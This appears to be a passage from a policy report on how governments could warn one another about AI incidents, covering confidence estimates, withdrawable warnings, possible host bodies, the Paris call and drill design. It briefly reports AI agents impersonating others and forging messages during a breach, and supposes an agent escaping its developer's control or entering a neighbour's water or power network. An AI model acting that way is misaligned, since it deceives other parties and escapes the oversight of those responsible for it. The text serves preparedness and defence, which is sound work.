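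The Hamburg officials had good reason to hurry, but Spain bore most of the cost of their mistake. A government that wrongly names a foreign AI company could do similar damage, and hospitals might switch off a working system. Governments should normally warn each other privately first and tell the public how to stay safe. They can name a suspected source publicly when people need the name to protect themselves, or once the evidence is strong.

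### Stating confidence

False alarms do less damage when recipients know how likely the sender thought the danger was, but words convey this poorly. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. Official scales have not removed the problem, because they define the same word differently. "Likely" means 55 to 75 per cent in British intelligence assessments, but at least 66 per cent in reports by the UN's climate panel.

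An AI warning should therefore give separate numbers for each kind of uncertainty. The illustrative figures below show how a government might have done this in the earlier example of a hospital agent that multiplied the doses of a heart drug by ten.

| Question | Estimate after six hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone suffer severe harm in the next week if nobody acts? | 5–20% | One wrong dose reached a patient, and staff stopped several others |
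| Did the AI agent cause the errors? | 70–90% | The pharmacist's account; nobody has checked the agent's logs |
| Have the errors spread beyond this hospital? | 10–40% | Hospitals in two other countries use the agent but have not checked |
| Was it an accident? | 80–95% | No sign of an intruder so far |

The column on the basis for each estimate matters as much as the numbers, because a 10 per cent estimate based on a week of log analysis deserves more trust than the same figure from a hurried telephone call.

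Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies here too, because an official may be guessing, but it is weaker for a single incident than for human extinction, since investigators can soon check whether the errors had spread. Governments could also compare past estimates with what happened. If about one in ten of the warnings marked "10 per cent" turn out to be right, the estimates were accurate, including those for the other nine. With only a few incidents a year, it would take a long time to find out whose estimates are reliable.

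### Warnings that a government can withdraw

Tsunami forecasters can't wait for certainty, so they send a first warning based on an earthquake's size and location, then revise it when sensors measure the wave. After an earthquake in Alaska's Aleutian Islands in November 2003, a deep-sea sensor showed that the tsunami was small, so forecasters cancelled the warning and Hawaii avoided a costly coastal evacuation.

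A provisional AI warning could work in the same way. It should state what evidence would confirm or cancel it, and expire after a set time, such as 48 hours, unless the sender renews it. Anyone who passes the warning on should have to pass on its withdrawal too. Otherwise a hospital could keep a safe system switched off because it never received the withdrawal.

Provisional warnings also let governments postpone major decisions. In 1976, after a soldier at a US army base died of swine flu, the US government set out to vaccinate almost the whole population. More than 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme, after investigators linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disorder. The expected pandemic never came. In an official review, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised the government for deciding more than it had to at the start. The government could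 have produced the vaccine and waited for more cases before using it.

Waiting for evidence can also help governments agree on what to do. In the illustration, A and B both send a warning but disagree about the shutdown, which is justified only if the risk is at least 5 per cent. Suppose that a hospital abroad then finds the same errors, and that this is ten times as likely if the agent has a dangerous fault than if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability, A's estimate rises from 1 to about 9 per cent, and B's from 10 to about 53 per cent. Both governments now support the shutdown because their estimates exceed 5 per cent, although those estimates still differ widely.

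### Assessing an incident together

A and B could reach that agreement only because both accepted the new evidence and agreed on its strength. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that economic incentives may bias the evidence companies collect about their own systems. If one government relied on a developer's account and another distrusted it, a shared form would not bring their estimates closer.

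The UN panel's brief on Hugging Face shows what a joint assessment could look like. The panel used disclosures by both companies and an independent investigation by METR, which tests AI models. It found that network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and the response had all failed, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Governments can accept this finding whether they blame careless engineering or the agents' training. The panel published the brief as a first version and promised to post updates and keep earlier versions available. Its mandate is to record disagreements as well as consensus, which is useful because a sceptical government could easily dismiss a text that hid them.

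The brief appeared on 21 September, two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach, which is fast for an international scientific body but far too slow for a crisis. An emergency assessment would need a small group of specialists who already had permission to see the relevant logs and could publish a first page within a day. That page could list the facts the specialists agree on, the facts they dispute and the evidence they still need. Each government could then add its own estimate of the risk.

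Such a group would also need the trust of the countries where most frontier developers are based. The UN panel has American, Chinese and Russian members, but they serve as individuals, and the US voted against the panel's appointment. The 2026 safety report's advisory panel had a Chinese nominee but none listed from the US. A sceptical government could also reasonably decline to count the two assessments as separate opinions, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two other scientists worked on both.

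In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, acknowledged that countries do not trust one another and proposed starting with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting, according to Biometric Update. Governments could begin with a past incident, such as the Hugging Face breach. If American and Chinese specialists examined the same logs and separately wrote down what they thought had happened, they would learn whether they disagree about the evidence or only about what it means for the future.

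## Who could run the coordination, and how would it be tested?

Someone has to maintain the report forms and contact lists, manage joint assessments, pass on warnings at night, find specialists who can read an AI agent's logs, and organise exercises that reveal weaknesses. No international body does all of this for AI today, but governments could divide the jobs among several bodies.

### What the possible hosts do now

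The strongest candidate for the technical work is a network of national AI institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the EU as founding members, and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, calls the network the most viable host for cross-border teams of emergency specialists. Some of the network's members have agreements with developers that give them access other institutions lack.

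But the institutes mostly measure what models can do, which is a different job from responding to warnings. In the Medicare case, Australia's institute heard about the breach four days after the signals directorate did. The paper therefore recommends that governments give the institutes a formal, funded role in crises.

| Possible host | Members | Technical skill | Power to obtain facts | Cover at night | Work on incidents today |
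|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain and the EU but not China | High | Mostly voluntary agreements with developers | None announced | Tests models jointly |
| OECD | 38 mostly high-income states | Strong on definitions and data | None | None announced | Publishes definitions and a report format, and tracks incidents in the news |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Depends on members | None of its own | None announced for AI | Promotes a voluntary code for developers |
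| UN bodies | Nearly every state | A scientific panel | None | Depends on each state's contact point | Has reviewed the Hugging Face breach and keeps a directory for cyber incidents |
| FSB | Authorities from 24 jurisdictions, including the US and China | High in finance | Through members, over financial firms | Depends on members | Maintains a common report form |
| Direct links | Usually two states | Depends on the offices | Each state's own law | Possible through cyber-response centres | Varies, and the US-China channel has no announced staff |

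None of the international bodies can compel a developer to hand over its logs, so none can replace domestic reporting laws.

The OECD's incident monitor relies on news reports, so it usually records an event only after journalists have covered it. This makes the monitor too slow for warnings but useful for research, and the OECD is a sensible choice to maintain the shared report form. The G7 has no permanent secretariat. France held the presidency when the G7's digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, and another government will set next year's agenda. The G7 is better suited to putting pressure on developers, several of which are based in its member states, than to running the coordination.

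China has also founded a possible host, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mostly by researchers in Beijing. The chair of the accompanying conference called for early warning, emergency response and international crisis-management mechanisms. If the new organisation and the network of institutes each built a warning system, a shared form would let messages pass between them. The UN could keep the common directory, because it is the only one of these hosts that nearly every state belongs to.

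Countries should send urgent warnings directly to each other, without waiting for an international secretariat to open. National cyber-response centres are the best place to receive them because many already have staff on duty at night, and the AI institutes could keep a specialist on call. Pairs of countries can extend these links. France and Germany, for example, said in July 2026 that they would cooperate more closely on AI safety, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). The FSB could bring in financial authorities when an incident threatens banks.

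When the work is divided, an incident can go unhandled because two bodies each expect the other to act. The governments involved should therefore name one office to run the exercises and publish the results.

### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that far-reaching agreement on AI may become possible only after a crisis. The US and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, other states worry about access to the technology, and regulators lack the money and skill to check what companies tell them. A severe shock could make inaction worse for governments than agreement and weaken those who would normally block it. But the opportunity would be short, and governments in a hurry tend to use the institutions they already have. Governments should therefore draft protocols now and extend existing bodies.

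The paper recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements. Negotiators would settle the scope, main duties, language and broad approach to compliance in advance. They would also divide the text into modules, so that governments could activate the part on biological weapons, for example, without the part on financial markets. They could leave the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty states give up, until the agreement is about to take effect. This makes an early draft easier to write, but governments would then have to argue over those questions in the middle of the crisis.

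The paper cites an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a model. A draft on phasing down a group of refrigerant gases was ready years before states adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016. Informal talks, in which countries could test ideas without committing themselves, helped prepare the deal. The example supports early drafting, but not the claim that agreement needs a crisis, because no sudden disaster preceded the Kigali meeting.

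The paper bases its argument about crises on the financial crash of 2007–08, WannaCry and COVID-19. The crash led to the most reform because it hit all the major economies at once, regulators broadly understood how the trouble was spreading, and they already had institutions to strengthen. Poorer countries had little say in the rules that followed, which is another reason to draft rules before a crisis, while there is still time to consult those countries.

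WannaCry led Britain to centralise its response to cyber-attacks but changed little internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack helped clarify that states should not target critical infrastructure such as hospitals, but UN members had already endorsed a norm to that effect in 2015.

COVID-19 is the hardest case for the argument. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet Wilkinson and colleagues find that the pandemic produced few or no lasting international mechanisms for handling similar threats. Governments did amend the health regulations in 2024 and adopt a pandemic agreement in 2025, but they note that the agreement's guidance on sharing vaccines and financing preparedness is either non-binding or missing.

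When the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, the health regulations had given states contact points and a 24-hour deadline for more than a decade. Many governments still did little until March. Wilkinson and colleagues blame the WHO's weakness, disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and governments that put their own countries first. An AI protocol should therefore also specify what a government will do within hours of receiving a warning, such as asking its hospitals whether they use the system.

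The paper concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers equally, and it falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions. An AI crisis could easily fail to meet the first two conditions. If an American AI agent damaged the Chinese power grid, the harm would be one-sided, and officials might argue for weeks about whether it was an attack. Because the paper selected only three cases, it also can't show how often crises lead to agreement, or how often states agree without a crisis.

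Events since the paper came out in March 2026 also test its argument. The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches killed nobody, but within months the US and China had announced a channel for AI incidents, 22 other leaders had called for shared incident reports, and Australia had promised a law. None of these is a binding international agreement, so the paper may still be right about far-reaching rules. But governments evidently will discuss procedures without waiting for a catastrophe, and the paper accepts that limited coordination is possible in narrow fields.

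### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, six states and a group of AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and counts ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. Libnanews (2026), which follows the French presidency's announcement, reports seven participating companies, including Microsoft. Seven may be the number that joined the online meeting where President Emmanuel Macron presented the call.

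The US, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call, which remains open to others. Britain and Japan, two of the countries best equipped to help, are also missing from BetaKit's list, although their prime ministers took part in the discussions. Britain's Andy Burnham offered the expertise of his country's AI institute and wants to make AI a top priority for the G20 when Britain chairs it in 2027. Japan's Sanae Takaichi said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

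According to the call, "Frontier models transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Libnanews describes the last promise instead as a commitment to provide mechanisms for interrupting models. The difference matters in a crisis because a company can have such a mechanism and refuse to use it. Governments that signed should ask each company who is allowed to order a shutdown and whether a foreign government can request one.

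The call is still useful because it gives foreign governments a promise from American developers whose own government has not signed. But neither account specifies who should receive an early warning or how soon, and Libnanews notes that the French announcement includes no timetable or penalties. OpenAI took at least 29 days to warn Australia about the Medicare breach. It is unclear whether a similar delay would break the new promise, particularly if the affected country had not signed.

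### Which states could take part now?

The World Internet Conference compared how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Its researchers looked for public evidence on 22 indicators and graded each country on all of them. The top two grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". Four of the indicators are especially relevant to a crisis.

| Capacity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements | Minimum evidence required |
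|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 16 of 24 | An official body responsible for monitoring, a risk report, and either regular reports or public warnings |
| Responding to emergencies | Around 40% | A plan that covers AI, some coordination, review or recovery, and an exercise or real case |
| Warning and practising across borders | 7 of 24 | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either a sharing arrangement or a joint notice |
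| Reporting incidents | 6 of 24 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of handling a real case |

Only six of the 24 countries qualify on reporting, so at most six can have all four capacities. The sample includes every G7 member, China, India and most of the other countries with large AI industries, so the share among all states is probably smaller.

The grades can be too generous because researchers counted EU law for France, Germany and Italy, even though developers of general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office in Brussels. Researchers could also count the laws of individual American states. The grades can also be too harsh, because a secret emergency plan leaves no public evidence. The data stop at 31 August 2026, so they exclude the later US federal guidance on control incidents. The researchers are not entirely neutral, because the report presents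 the World Internet Conference as a platform that could connect countries.

Experts who met in London in December 2025 were similarly doubtful about national preparations. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, an account of that meeting of 36 people from 12 countries, includes the heading "Response capacity exists on paper only". It adds that investigators often cannot determine which AI system was involved in an incident or where else it is in use. A country with that problem could receive a warning without knowing which hospitals to call.

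States can do different jobs. Most have a national cyber team that could probably receive a warning now if someone gave the duty officer a form and a list of AI specialists. Fewer could send a good warning, because that takes access to a developer's records. Most founding members of the network of institutes have both technical staff and a cyber team, so they are the natural group to start with. Smaller states could share specialists through regional centres, which Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend.

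### Practising a warning

Responders in Israel and Jordan faced a similar task on a smaller scale. They wanted to coordinate what they told the public on social media after an earthquake affecting both countries, and they developed a joint procedure around a simulated one. Tomer Simon, who helped build the procedure, writes in *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), a study of the 2026 agent incidents, that it came from structured expert consensus. In this kind of process, experts usually comment on draft steps over several rounds until they agree on most of them.

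AI authorities could copy this method and let the people who would send and receive warnings write the procedure, instead of diplomats. The example also shows that two countries with a difficult relationship can prepare for a shared emergency. But nobody causes an earthquake, so neither side had a fault to hide, and public messages contain few secrets. Neither condition would hold if a company's AI agent had broken into a neighbour's power grid.

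Seven of the 24 countries in the Beijing comparison had joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. The comparison does not name the exercises, but its sources include reports from regional networks of cyber teams, so many were probably drills in which human attackers used AI. The network of institutes held a joint exercise in July 2025 to test AI agents. Such an exercise can show whether laboratories get comparable results, but not whether anyone would respond to an emergency call. There is no clear public record of governments practising how to warn one another about an agent that has escaped its developer's control.

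Such an exercise could run like this:

1. Early on a Sunday, without notice, organisers tell country A's duty officer that an agent from a developer in A has entered a water company's network in country B. The officer has to find B's contact point and send the shared minimum report.
2. B has to route the warning to someone who can disconnect the agent, and find out where else in B the same system is running.
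3. The organisers cut off the main channel. Simon notes that people who lose their usual means of communication turn to whatever still works, as British hospital staff turned to WhatsApp during WannaCry. The exercise would show whether A and B choose the same fallback.
4. A forged warning tells B to switch off a hospital system. B should refuse to act until it has checked the sender.
5. A corrects part of its original warning, and the organisers check whether everyone who received the first version also gets the correction.

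Agents themselves forged messages during the Hugging Face incident, when any agent could post under any name and some impersonated others. Part of the group then began to sign messages cryptographically so that recipients could check who had sent them. Governments should have signatures or agreed call-back numbers in place before a crisis.

The scenario should also move fast. In the same incident, more than 50 agents joined the improvised message system within a few hours and exchanged over 1,000 messages. An exercise that gives officials a day to discuss each development would prepare them for a slower crisis than this one.

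In a joint drill, each government should take a turn as the home of the developer at fault, since that is when officials are most tempted to delay. Developers should take part too, because only their engineers can supply the logs. Like the EU's cyber exercises, the drill can't show whether a government would admit an embarrassing failure, but it can teach officials whom to call, so they can't later use not knowing as an excuse.

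### Three measures

The time to reach the right office should be measured from when the sender transmits the warning until a person with authority to act confirms reading it. Automatic replies do not count. By this measure, OpenAI's email took five days to reach Australia's signals directorate. Governments could aim for one hour and should publish the slowest result as well as the typical one, because an average can hide long delays, such as those at an office with no staff on Sundays.

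Organisers can assess the report itself by the share of required fields completed. "Not yet checked" should count as an answer, but a blank should not. A government that fills in nine of the ten fields in the draft minimum report scores 90 per cent, but its report may be useless if it omits who can stop the system. Organisers should therefore record separately whether the essential fields were completed. Because they wrote the scenario, they can also count wrong answers.

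To find out how often two governments classify the same case alike, organisers give both the same files and ask them to choose independently between escalating, sending an alert and discarding the case. Suppose that A and B classify 20 files with these invented results:

| | B escalates | B sends an alert | B discards | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A escalates | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| A sends an alert | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
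| A discards | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total for B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

They agree on 3 + 2 + 9 = 14 files, or 70 per cent. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both discard at least half of the files. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, corrects for it:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each government kept its totals but assigned the files at random. In the example, *p*ₑ is (5 × 4 + 5 × 4 + 10 × 12) / 400, or 0.4, so *κ* is (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 0.5. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 20 files, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

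The correction is important because most real cases will be minor. If two governments each discarded nine cases in ten at random and sent alerts for the rest, they would still agree 82 per cent of the time.

In one of the 20 files, A would mobilise other governments and B would do nothing, which is a much more serious disagreement than one over whether to alert or escalate. The two governments should review that file together to find the step where their judgments diverged. If they read a word such as "contained" differently, they can rewrite the definition. If they understood the facts in the same way but B tolerates more risk, a better definition will not help, but A will know to warn B even when B would not have sent a warning itself.
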